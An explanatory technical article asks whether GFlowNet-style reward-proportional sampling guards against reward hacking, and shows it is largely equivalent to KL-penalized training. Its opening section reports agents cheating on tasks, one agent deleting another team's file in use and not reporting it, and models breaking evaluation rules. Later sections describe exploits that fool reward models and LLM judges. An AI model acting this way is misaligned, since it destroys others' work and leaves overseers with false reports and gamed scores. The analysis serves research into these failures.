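# Does sampling in proportion to reward make language models less prone to reward hacking?

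## What are reward hacking and reward-proportional sampling?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring rather than by doing its task well. In reward-proportional sampling, a system learns to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to that output's reward, so an output with twice the reward appears twice as often. Developers of language models more often train toward the highest-scoring outputs. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) suggested that sampling could help prevent reward hacking. It used generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a 2021 technique first used to find varied, high-scoring candidates in scientific discovery.

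### Outputs and their scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one of them, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a stop symbol. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities at each step:

π(y) = π(first token) · π(second token | first) · … · π(stop | all tokens so far)

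If a model picks the first token of a two-token answer with probability 0.5, picks the second with probability 0.4, and then stops with probability 0.5, it gives that answer with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Every possible answer has a probability like this, so for each prompt the model defines a distribution over everything it could write. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The reference policy, π0, is the model before reward training.

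Reward training requires a number for each output, usually from a reward model or an automatic checker. A reward model is a second neural network that developers train on human judgments, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt, to predict which answers people will prefer. An automatic checker is a program that compares a final answer with a stored solution or runs code against a set of tests.

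Reward models and tests both produce a proxy reward, a computable score that developers use in training or selection. The true reward is the quality they want. Human raters make mistakes and judge only a small sample of outputs, so a reward model has to extrapolate to text unlike anything the raters saw. Tests check a program on only some inputs. Nobody can write the true reward as a formula, so experimenters often approximate it with a gold reward, a stronger evaluator that they keep out of training.

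### When the score and the goal come apart

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) uses school tests to illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Suppose a school's funding depends on its test results. At first the teachers cover the syllabus more thoroughly, and the pupils' knowledge and scores rise together. When those gains run out, the teachers can still raise scores by drilling pupils on the phrasing of past papers and dropping whatever the test leaves out, but the pupils then learn less.

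The test score here is the proxy reward and learning is the true reward. Drilling is reward hacking. A test paper full of memorized answers that the pupil does not understand is an exploit, meaning an output whose proxy reward is far above its true reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which more optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Reward hacking can occur without overoptimization, for example when a few pupils memorize answers while the average pupil is still learning more.

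Current AI systems do this at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup opened to the public in December 2026, lists how often AI agents (models that carry out a job in many steps, using software tools) cheat on ordinary tasks. The share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also described a failure in which an agent, told to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion did free up space, which is all that a simple check would have measured.

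In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its tests of hacking skill. Models in these tests have to find a hidden string inside a simulated computer system, and rules limit what they may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis broke those limits in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or by attacking a machine that was not the target. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI inferred that the details of training, and not just capability, do much to shape the behavior. That is a reason to look at training objectives, but the results don't compare samplers with maximizers, and the models differ in size, data and training method all at once.

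### Maximizing, sampling and tilting

A maximizer puts all its probability on the output with the highest proxy reward. Training approaches this limit when it adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, which is the average score of the outputs weighted by how often the policy produces them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, works in this direction. Best-of-n selection gets there without any training: a program draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. (A quantilizer, another alternative to maximizing, draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of the reference policy's outputs.)

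A reward-proportional sampler has a different target:

π(y) = R(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of R over all possible outputs

R must not be negative, and the scores of many reward models are. Raw scores have a worse problem in text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Give each of those strings even a tiny reward, and together they outweigh every sensible answer. Researchers therefore usually build the reference policy into R, which produces the tilted distribution:

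π(y) = π0(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy reward, which may now be negative, and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how sharply the target concentrates on high-scoring outputs. The tilted distribution is reward-proportional sampling with R(y) = π0(y) · exp(β · r(y)). Because the probability is proportional to this product, an output with an excellent score can remain rare if the reference policy π0 almost never produces it.

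In a simple example, a model can give only three answers to a question: a vague one, a correct one, and a correct one with a clear explanation. These earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which exactly match what the designers want.

| | Score | Reference policy | In proportion to score | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 5 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 | 60% | 17% | 28% | under 0.1% | 0% |
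| Correct | 2 | 30% | 33% | 38% | 2% | 0% |
| Correct and clear | 3 | 10% | 50% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| Average score | | 1.50 | 2.33 | 2.06 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| KL divergence from reference | | 0 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 2.18 | 2.30 |

For β = 1 the three weights are 0.6·e = 1.63, 0.3·e² = 2.22 and 0.1·e³ = 2.01. They add up to Z = 5.86, and the clear answer's share is 2.01/5.86, or 34%.

The bottom row gives the KL divergence, a measure of how far a new policy has moved from the reference policy:

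KL(π‖π0) = sum over all y of π(y) · log[π(y)/π0(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produced. The pressure from best-of-n can be measured on the same scale. With n = 4, the program returns the clear answer unless all four draws miss it. Each draw has a 90% chance of missing, so the chance of returning the clear answer is 1 − 0.9⁴, again about 34%. With n = 20, it is 88%.

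At β = 0, every exponential equals 1 and the tilted distribution is the reference policy. As β grows, the odds between two outputs with different scores change by a factor of exp(β × the difference in score), which has no upper limit. As β approaches infinity, all the probability goes to the top-scoring output and the sampler becomes a maximizer. (If several outputs tie for the top score, they share the probability in the ratio that the reference policy gave them.) Practical settings can be close to maximizing, so a sampler is not necessarily a gentle optimizer. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which trains reasoning models to match a reward distribution, sets β to 15 and rescales the rewards within each group of answers to a standard deviation of one. In the formula above, one standard deviation of reward would then multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁵, more than three million, before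 *FlowRL*'s further adjustment for answer length.

In the three-answer example, sampling only does harm because the scores are right. Any probability the sampler leaves on the vague answer lowers the average quality, and at β = 1 the average score is 2.06, compared with 3 for a maximizer. Someone who wants varied answers might accept that loss, but as a protection against reward hacking, sampling can make up for it only where the scores are wrong.

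### How GFlowNet training works

Nobody can compute Z for real text by adding up 10^94 terms. Drawing from the target one token at a time is no easier, because the right probability for the next token depends on the total reward of all the outputs that could follow from it. GFlowNet training avoids the sum by having the model learn the target from individual outputs. The name refers to a flow in which a quantity Z enters at the empty text, divides at each choice of token, and should arrive at each finished output y in the amount R(y).

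The trajectory balance loss measures how far one output is from meeting that condition. A trajectory is the series of steps the model takes to build the output.

L(y) = (log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

- log π(y) is the log-probability that the current model gives to the output, which is a sum over its tokens.
- log R(y) is the log of the weight the output should have. For the tilted distribution it equals log π0(y) + β · r(y).
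- log Z is a running estimate of the total weight for the prompt. Zhu and colleagues obtain it from a small three-layer network that takes the model's internal representation of the prompt as input and learns alongside the policy.

Suppose training starts from the reference policy in the table, with β = 1 and a correct estimate of Z, so that log Z = 1.77. The expression inside the brackets is +0.77 for the vague answer, −0.23 for the correct one and −1.23 for the clear one. A positive value means the answer is too probable, so a training step lowers its probability; a negative value has the opposite effect. The clear answer has the largest loss, 1.52, and its probability rises, but only to 34%. Above 34%, the expression becomes positive and training lowers the probability again. A maximizer's training has no such turning point and keeps raising the best answer's probability toward 100%.

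If the loss is zero on every output, then log π(y) = log R(y) − log Z for every y, so π(y) = R(y)/Z. Because probabilities add up to one, the learned Z must equal the sum of all the rewards, which makes the target the only distribution with zero loss. Bengio and colleagues write that zero loss corresponds to exactly the desired probabilities for GFlowNet objectives in general, but that real networks fall short of it because computing power is finite.

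For the model to sample in proportion to reward, the loss must be zero on every output, not just on those drawn in training. If training only ever draws the vague and the correct answers, the model can settle at 42% and 58%, with an estimate of Z of 3.85. It then has zero loss on both but never produces the clear answer. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the exploration problem, in which a network can miss a whole region of high reward until training happens to visit it. Hu and colleagues try to reduce the risk by taking training outputs from three places: the current model, a version of it with an altered sampling temperature, and a store of earlier outputs. Their loss, subtrajectory balance, is closely related to trajectory balance but applies the condition to stretches of an output as well as to the whole.

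GFlowNet training does reach its target on a small problem. Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favored some numbers. PPO taught it to answer with valid numbers but left the distribution badly skewed, as expected, because all valid numbers earned the same reward and a maximizer gains nothing by evening out their probabilities. After GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution had fallen from 3.37 to about 0.0001. However, the task has only about a hundred valid outputs, vastly fewer than free text.

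### The claim and who makes it

Hu and colleagues state the safety claim most directly in their paper's ethics statement, where they list training on human feedback or another outside score as one research area that could benefit from GFlowNet training. They write that varied samples "can help prevent 'reward hacking'" and can keep a model from fitting too closely to a wrong target. This claim is modest and concerns a possible application rather than one of their experiments. In the main text, they make a stronger claim based on an arithmetic experiment. They describe GFlowNet training as robust to a misspecified reward because it matches the entire distribution and so does not collapse onto a single mode (a cluster of high-scoring outputs).

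The reasoning has some force. If a maximizer settles on a single cluster of exploits, everything the model writes is an exploit, while a sampler with the same scores would also produce outputs from the other clusters. But the training loss contains only the proxy reward, so a mistaken high score counts as much as a deserved one. Sampling from more clusters therefore limits the damage only to the extent that good outputs hold a large share of the total weight.

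Zhu and colleagues recommend distribution matching for a related reason. They argue that methods that maximize reward over-optimize the dominant reward signal and neglect rarer but valid lines of reasoning. They emphasize this loss of variety, which can happen even when every score is correct.

Bengio and colleagues connect GFlowNets with misspecified goals differently. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would estimate how probable statements are, and suggest GFlowNets as one tool for training it. The GFlowNet would sample theories about the world, weighting each by its prior probability times how well it predicts the data. They also contrast reward maximization, which can settle on any one policy that scores well, with reward matching, which seeks all the ways of scoring well, but they use this as an analogy for the difference between committing to one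 explanation and considering every plausible one.

The protection they describe comes from averaging over those explanations. If two readings of an instruction are equally plausible, and an action is 90% likely to cause harm on one reading and 10% likely on the other, the average risk is 50%, and a cautious system can refuse to act. A language model that samples answers in proportion to a single reward model's scores uses only one reading, so it can't average over several.

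## Is a sampler different from a maximizer that has a KL penalty?

Often the difference is only one of name. The usual recipe for training a language model on human preferences does not maximize expected reward alone. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its reference policy:

J(π) = E[r] − (1/β) · KL(π‖π0)

Here E[r] is the expected proxy reward and 1/β is the penalty weight. Many papers write β for the penalty weight, so their β is the reciprocal of this one. The policy that maximizes J is the tilted distribution, which is also the target of a GFlowNet whose reward includes the reference policy.

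### One objective written two ways

The proof needs only the definition of KL divergence. Write π* for the tilted distribution, π0(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z.

1. Both terms of J are averages over the policy's own outputs, so they fit into one sum:
 J(π) = sum over y of π(y) · [r(y) − (1/β) · log(π(y)/π0(y))]
2. Take out a factor of −1/β:
 J(π) = −(1/β) · sum of π(y) · [log(π(y)/π0(y)) − β · r(y)]
3. Since β · r(y) is the logarithm of exp(β · r(y)), it can move into the fraction:
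 J(π) = −(1/β) · sum of π(y) · log[π(y) / (π0(y) · exp(β · r(y)))]
4. The new denominator equals Z · π*(y). Splitting off Z gives:
 J(π) = (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π‖π*)

The first term depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can't change it. The second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore maximized only at π = π*. Unlike the original penalty, which measures how far π is from the reference policy, this divergence measures how far π is from the target π*.

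The three-answer example, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, illustrates the identity. At β = 1, the constant log Z is 1.77, and the two columns below add up to it in every row.

| Policy | J at β = 1 | KL divergence from the β = 1 target |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| In proportion to score | 1.71 | 0.06 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 5 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Maximizer | 0.70 | 1.07 |

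The pure maximizer has the highest average score, 3.00, but comes last here because its KL penalty for moving so far from the starting model is 2.30. A developer who ran KL-penalized training to its optimum would get a model that gives the clear answer 34% of the time, just like the sampler.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) sets out this result for language models. It treats the reference policy as the prior, the factor exp(β · r) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Training a model toward a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence is a standard technique called variational inference. This Bayesian view comes from control as inference, an older tradition that treats "this behavior is optimal" as an observation and infers which behavior would best explain it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues,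 2026) traces that tradition back to 1997.

Hwang and colleagues also show that the target can be reached without training the language model. Their method runs several copies of an agent in parallel, and at intervals it drops the copies with poor prospects and duplicates the promising ones. A small separate model estimates those prospects. If the estimates are exact, the results approach the tilted distribution as the number of copies grows. When a user wants only one answer, however, the researchers suggest keeping the run with the highest reward, which makes the method close to best-of-n instead of a sampler.

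The choice of target is therefore separate from the choice of training method. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish a target that misrepresents what people want from training that fails to reach the target. An exploit that has a large share of the probability in the tilted distribution is a problem with the target, and replacing PPO with a GFlowNet loss does not change that share.

Sampling in proportion to reward, with no reference policy in the reward, also matches the optimum of a maximizer with a KL penalty. *SkillFlow* (2026), which trains a model to coordinate agents' skills, proves that sampling in proportion to R^β is optimal for a reinforcement-learning objective in which the reward is log R, rather than R, and an entropy bonus has weight 1/β. (Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.) An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

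The random-number experiment by Hu and colleagues gave the GFlowNet and the KL-penalized maximizer different targets. When all valid numbers earn the same reward, the best policy under a penalty toward the original model is that model with the invalid outputs removed, so it keeps the original's skew among valid numbers. With an entropy bonus instead, the best policy would have been uniform, like the GFlowNet's target.

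### The training steps match as well

For text, the standard GFlowNet losses are closely related to existing reinforcement-learning losses, and in some cases identical to them, even though methods with the same optimum can reach it in quite different ways.

Start with the trajectory balance loss, (log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))². Its gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's weights, is

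2 · (log Z + log π(y) − log R(y)) · ∇log π(y)

where ∇log π(y) is the adjustment that makes output y more likely. The gradient of KL(π‖π*) is the average, over outputs from the current model, of

log[π(y)/π*(y)] · ∇log π(y)

Because log π*(y) equals log R(y) − log Z, the two expressions are the same apart from the factor of 2. An error in the estimate of Z doesn't change the average gradient. It adds the same constant to every bracket, and a constant times ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the model's own outputs because their probabilities always sum to 1.

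*Trajectory balance* (2022), the paper that introduced the loss, already contained a version of this argument in an appendix. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) developed it and found that, when the samples come from the current model, the two methods differ only in how they reduce the noise in their gradient estimates. (For objects other than text, this also requires a fixed rule for how a finished object breaks down into steps.)

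Proposition 1 of *FlowRL* is the same result for reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues prove that if every output comes from the current policy, minimizing trajectory balance has the same gradient on average as minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to the reward distribution, though individual updates can differ. Their training meets this condition only roughly, because it reuses outputs from slightly older versions of the model and reweights them to compensate. A proposition in the appendix rewrites the objective as the sum of expected reward, a term for agreement with the reference model, and entropy. Apart from a constant, that sum is β times J, the KL-penalized objective. *FlowRL* presents its method as a shift away from reward maximization, which is true relative to training without a KL penalty. The method differs from training with a penalty in the value of β and the details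 of the algorithm.

Two other results hold for any set of training samples, because they equate the losses themselves and not just their average gradients. Hu and colleagues note that, for generating sequences, their subtrajectory balance loss is equivalent to path consistency learning, a 2017 method from entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. Path consistency requires rewards, log-probabilities and estimated future value to balance along every stretch of a sequence. The equivalence holds because a model writes text from left to right, so each partial text has exactly one predecessor. But a program can often assemble the same molecule in several orders, and the reinforcement-learning reward then needs a correction for the number of routes.

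The other result concerns relative trajectory balance, a loss that Siddarth Venkatraman and colleagues introduced in 2024 for sampling from a tilted distribution. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, showed that it is the same as a 2018 reinforcement-learning loss with a KL penalty. Multiply the bracket log π0(y) + β · r(y) − log Z − log π(y) by 1/β, and the result is

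r(y) + (1/β) · log[π0(y)/π(y)] − (1/β) · log Z

This is the quantity that Trust-PCL squares, with (1/β) · log Z as the estimated value of the starting point. The two losses differ only by a factor of β². This equivalence requires only that the rewards along a trajectory add up to the final score, which they do when the model receives a single score at the end. One of the paper's four authors, Yoshua Bengio, helped invent GFlowNets, so the result does not come from proponents of a rival method.

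Deleu and colleagues revisited a 2024 experiment that had seemed to show a weakness in KL-penalized training. The task was to reweight a distribution with 25 clusters of points. Relative trajectory balance recovered the target, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning missed some of the clusters. But the reinforcement learner had mistakenly been given exp(r) as its reward instead of r, probably because "reward" means different things in the two fields, so its optimum was a different distribution. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the same mistake would raise the clear answer's share from 34% to more than 99.99%. With the right reward, the same exploratory samples as the GFlowNet and a few smaller fixes, plain reinforcement learning recovered the target just as accurately. Deleu and colleagues still expect relative trajectory balance, under either of its names, to help on harder tasks.

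Developers have also used this family of losses outside GFlowNet research. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its large language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 with a version of the squared loss (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026, *f-Trajectory Balance*).

*DISA* and *GFlowRL*, two 2026 papers on distribution matching, defend the older contrast between samplers and maximizers. *DISA* objects that PPO and GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, never set the tilted distribution as an explicit target. Both algorithms work token by token and limit the size of each update. *GFlowRL* contrasts its own target, which it anchors to the reference policy, with GRPO's pursuit of expected reward. That contrast is accurate for GRPO without a KL penalty. But GRPO's objective, as Zhu and colleagues write it, includes a penalty toward the reference model, and the optimum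 of a penalized objective is the tilted distribution even if the algorithm never targets it explicitly. *DISA* does establish that PPO and GRPO can take a different path during training than methods that target this distribution directly, and may end at a different policy.

### What still differs

The clearest difference is between training with a penalty and training without one. Korbak and colleagues call the unpenalized optimum "distribution collapse". They treat it as a separate problem from a misspecified reward because it occurs even with a perfect reward and complete exploration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The derivation above gives the exact point at which the penalty and that pressure balance. The tuning does take work, but a GFlowNet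 that samples from the tilted distribution requires the same work, because someone has to choose its β.

A coding error can also remove the penalty's effect. Fawkes and Hartford describe one that Tang and Munos found in many open-source training programs in 2025. The programs estimated the penalty from sampled outputs and differentiated the estimate automatically, which ignores how changing the policy also changes which outputs it samples. The resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but doesn't pull the policy toward the reference policy. A baseline with this error behaves like an unpenalized maximizer, even though its stated objective includes a KL penalty.

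#### The effective temperature

A paper's reported β means little without the scale of its rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The equivalent KL penalty weight is 1/β, so a weight of 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000, and *FlowRL*'s β of 15 corresponds to a weight of about 0.07.

*FlowRL*'s adjustment for length complicates matters further. To keep long answers from producing huge gradients, Zhu and colleagues divide each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, |y|, but they leave the reward undivided. Setting their final loss to zero then gives

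log π(y) = log π0(y) + |y| · (β · r(y) − log Z)

The answer's length multiplies the reward in the exponent. Between two 100-token answers, a difference of one standard deviation in reward would change the odds by a factor of e¹⁵⁰⁰, compared with e¹⁵ under the unadjusted formula. Real training stops long before that point, but the exact solution is much closer to a maximizer than the unadjusted formula with β = 15 would be.

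The choice of reference policy can have a similar effect. In the Kimi loss, the reference is the version of the model that generated the current batch of answers, not the original model π0. If each round reached its optimum and the next round started from there, the policy after k rounds would be proportional to π0(y) · exp(k · β · r(y)). In the three-answer example, five rounds at β = 1 would raise the top answer's probability from 34% to 98%, the same as one round at β = 5.

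#### Where the training samples come from

The squared loss has a practical advantage when the samples do not come from the current model. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on their theory, explains that directly minimizing KL(π‖π*) requires outputs from the current policy. Using any other output requires weighting it by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than its source was, and those weights make the gradient very noisy. Trajectory balance can use stored or exploratory outputs without weights. Fawkes and Hartford state that the source of the samples must be able to produce everything in the target.

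In practice the advantage is less clear. When Zhu and colleagues removed the importance weights from *FlowRL*, its average math accuracy fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. Reinforcement learning can also train on off-policy samples, as Trust-PCL does.

The exploration methods that help a GFlowNet find neglected good outputs also help it find rare exploits. The loss then raises an exploit's probability to the level set by the target distribution, so a better sampler can produce more exploits than a worse one when the proxy reward is flawed.

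#### Which outputs a half-trained model covers

KL divergence depends on direction. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), averages over the model's outputs, so it penalizes the model little for omitting good ones. Suppose a policy in the three-answer example never gives the vague answer, which has 28% of the probability under the β = 1 target, and gives the other two in the same ratio as the target. Its reverse KL from the target is only 0.33, but the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), is infinite because it averages over the target, which includes the omitted answer.

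KL-penalized training and trajectory balance on the model's own samples both follow the gradient of the reverse KL. Fawkes and Hartford therefore describe standard trajectory balance as mode-seeking, meaning that an imperfect model tends to settle on a few clusters of likely outputs and neglect the rest. They also derive losses from other divergences. On a synthetic grid designed to test coverage, models trained with losses based on the forward KL and the Hellinger distance found more clusters than models trained with the standard loss. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that training on human feedback with a KL penalty is a special case of distribution matching. Methods that minimize the forward KL fall outside that case.

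A model too small to represent the target can end up far from it, even with the right objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. At β = 50, averaged over eight random base models, KL-penalized training made 99.6% of outputs valid. But the total variation distance from the target was 0.70, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Another bigram policy came within 0.36 of the target, but training did not lead to it because the reverse KL favors valid outputs over broad coverage. Trajectory balance on the model's own samples has the same average gradient, so it should have the same problem.

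*ARMOR* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in language models, relative to the reference policy. Strengthening the penalty sharply reduced KL(π‖π0), the quantity in the penalty, but KL(π0‖π) fell much more slowly. A trained model can therefore have a low KL(π‖π0) and still have lost many of the outputs the reference policy would write. By contrast, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that training on the reverse KL can improve one kind of output without changing the others, which may help a model retain what it knew.

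*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) shows that when a GFlowNet has not fully converged, the sum of its forward and reverse KL from the target is at most a constant times the square root of the remaining loss. The bound is looser if the training samples rarely include important parts of the output space.

#### When training stops

Most training runs end before they reach an optimum. If the penalty is very small, the target is almost a pure maximizer, and how far the model moves depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. Korbak and colleagues mention that in one set of experiments at the AI company Anthropic, the expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy throughout training, which their Bayesian account does not explain. The equivalence results don't cover this pattern either, because they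 describe only the optimum and not the course of training. Two methods with the same optimum can produce different numbers of exploits after 1,000 steps just because one of them is faster.

### Comparing at the same temperature

There are two fair ways to test a GFlowNet against PPO. The first is to give both the same target, by using the same reference policy, reward scale and β. If both methods reached the target, they would produce exploits at the same rate, so any difference in that rate would come from how each one falls short of the target. The second is to compare checkpoints that are equally far from the reference policy, as measured by KL(π‖π0), and score both with a gold reward. This suits methods that have no explicit β or that stop early. Given the *ARMOR* result, it would be sensible to report the forward KL as well.

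Without such controls, an effect of temperature can be mistaken for a difference between the methods. Suppose the third answer in the example were an exploit that received its score of 3 by mistake. A GFlowNet at β = 1 would produce it 34% of the time, and fully trained PPO with a penalty weight of 0.2 (β = 5) would produce it 98% of the time. The sampler would look far safer, but if the β values were swapped, PPO would look safer by the same margin. Zhu and colleagues gave *FlowRL* and its baselines the same learning rate, batch size and number of training steps, but those settings fix neither β nor the distance from the reference policy.

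## How much probability does an exact sampler give to the reward's mistakes?

An exact sampler can give an exploit almost none of the probability or nearly all of it, depending on how often the reference policy produces the exploit, how far the exploit's proxy reward exceeds that of good outputs, and the inverse temperature β. The calculations below assume perfect training, so the model samples exactly from its target distribution and any exploits come from that distribution.

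### The odds between two outputs

Take two outputs, a and b, and divide the tilted probability of a by that of b. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

π(a)/π(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · exp(β · (r(a) − r(b)))

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) state this as Proposition 1 in *GARDO*. They work on image generators, and their β is the penalty weight. They also point out that if the reference policy makes two outputs equally likely and the proxy reward is higher for the worse one, the worse one gets the higher probability.

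The formula does not include true reward, so two outputs with the same reference probability and proxy reward are equally likely to be sampled, even if one is excellent and the other worthless. A method needs other information to treat them differently. He and colleagues get it from two more reward models. They apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images in each batch whose proxy reward looks suspiciously high compared with the other two models' scores.

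The sampler also never reduces an exploit's probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every output some probability, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective does too. The paper presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but it applies to exploits as well as to neglected good answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a reference policy produces three kinds of answer:

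- Good answers have a total probability of 0.6. Their proxy reward and true reward are both 0.8.
- Ordinary answers have a total probability of 0.3999, and both of their rewards are 0.5.
- An exploit has a probability of 0.0001. Its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

At β = 40, dividing every weight by e³² keeps the numbers small. The good answers then weigh 0.6, the ordinary ones 0.3999 · e⁻¹² (about 0.000002) and the exploit 0.0001 · e⁸ = 0.298. The weights add up to 0.898, so the exploit's share is 0.298/0.898, or 33%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

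| β | Good | Ordinary | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 96.7% | 3.2% | 0.12% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 98.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 66.8% | under 0.001% | 33.2% | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 21.4% | under 0.001% | 78.6% | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

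Up to about β = 15, tilting mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, and the expected true reward rises to 0.795. After that, few ordinary answers are left, so the exploit gains probability at the good answers' expense and the true reward falls. The proxy reward rises throughout the table, so a developer who tracked only the proxy would see steady improvement. There are general theorems about when true reward peaks and then falls like this.

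The exploit and the good answers are equally likely when

0.6 · exp(0.8β) = 0.0001 · exp(β)

Dividing both sides by 0.0001 · exp(0.8β) gives exp(0.2β) = 6,000, so β = ln(6,000)/0.2 = 8.70/0.2, or about 43.5. In general, the crossover comes at

β = log[π0(good)/π0(exploit)] / [r(exploit) − r(good)]

The crossover grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. Making the exploit ten times rarer raises the crossover by 11.5, from 43.5 to 55, while doubling its lead over the good answers, from 0.2 to 0.4, halves the crossover. It is therefore hard to offset a large scoring error by starting from a model that rarely exploits it.

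A pure maximizer ignores both quantities and responds only to the order of the scores. If the exploit scored 0.801 instead of 1, a maximizer would still produce it every time, because the good answers score 0.8. The sampler's crossover would move to β = 8,700, and at β = 20 the exploit's odds relative to the good answers would be only 2% higher than at the start. The sampler's sensitivity to the size of the difference is an advantage when a reward model makes many small errors, though maximizing with a KL penalty shares it.

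He et al. trained an image generator to draw legible text, using a text-recognition score as the proxy reward. After 600 steps without a KL penalty, the text score had risen from 0.58 to 0.92, but the images' score from a separate model of human preferences had fallen from 9.70 to 8.32. An otherwise identical run with a penalty weight of 0.01 (β = 100) reached 0.86 on text and 9.89 on preference. These results come from a fixed number of steps rather than the optimum, so they show that a penalty can help but don't test the exact shares given by the formula.

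The odds formula also limits the probability of good outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. To avoid this, He and colleagues periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. As with the Kimi loss, each replacement raises the effective β. If every round ran to its optimum at β = 10 with an ordinary KL penalty on all outputs, the exploit in the table would have 0.12% of the probability after one round, 33% after four and 79% after five. GARDO relies on its outside check on suspicious scores to prevent this.

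### How rare and how overrated are real exploits?

The exploit's starting probability in the example is realistic for at least one small model. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied math answers graded by an LLM judge, a language model that compares each answer with a reference solution. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. They searched 174,760 responses from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 14 families of such answers and found 19 matching responses (0.011%). The search covered only known tricks, so the true rate could be higher.

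The proxy reward's error can be much larger than 0.2. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Reference answers from GPT-5 scored +17.48 on average and strings of random tokens scored −3.42, but gibberish optimized against the reward model averaged as much as +43.78. At β = 1 on these raw scores, the 26.3-point difference multiplies the odds of sampling the gibberish rather than a GPT-5 answer by about 260 billion.

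But the reference policy usually offers more protection than that against gibberish. If it gives each token of a 2,048-token string a probability of one in a thousand, the whole string has a probability of about 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴, and β would have to reach roughly 540 before one such string could compete with good answers. Short or fluent exploits get no such protection. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models overrate long answers and flattering ones, which ordinary language models often write. If the exploit in the worked example were a flattering answer with a reference probability of 5%, it would become as likely as the good answers at β = 12.4.

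Published settings for β are in this range before any adjustment for length. *GFlowRL* uses 8 by default, compared with *FlowRL*'s 15. It makes the same length adjustment as *FlowRL*, so if all answers were 1,000 tokens long, its exact solution would have an inverse temperature of 8,000. *GFlowRL* describes the resulting bias as mild in its appendix because the answers to any one prompt have similar lengths. Similar lengths keep the method from favoring long or short answers, but they don't lower the inverse temperature. On the reward scale of the worked example, a model trained to that exact solution would almost always produce the exploit.

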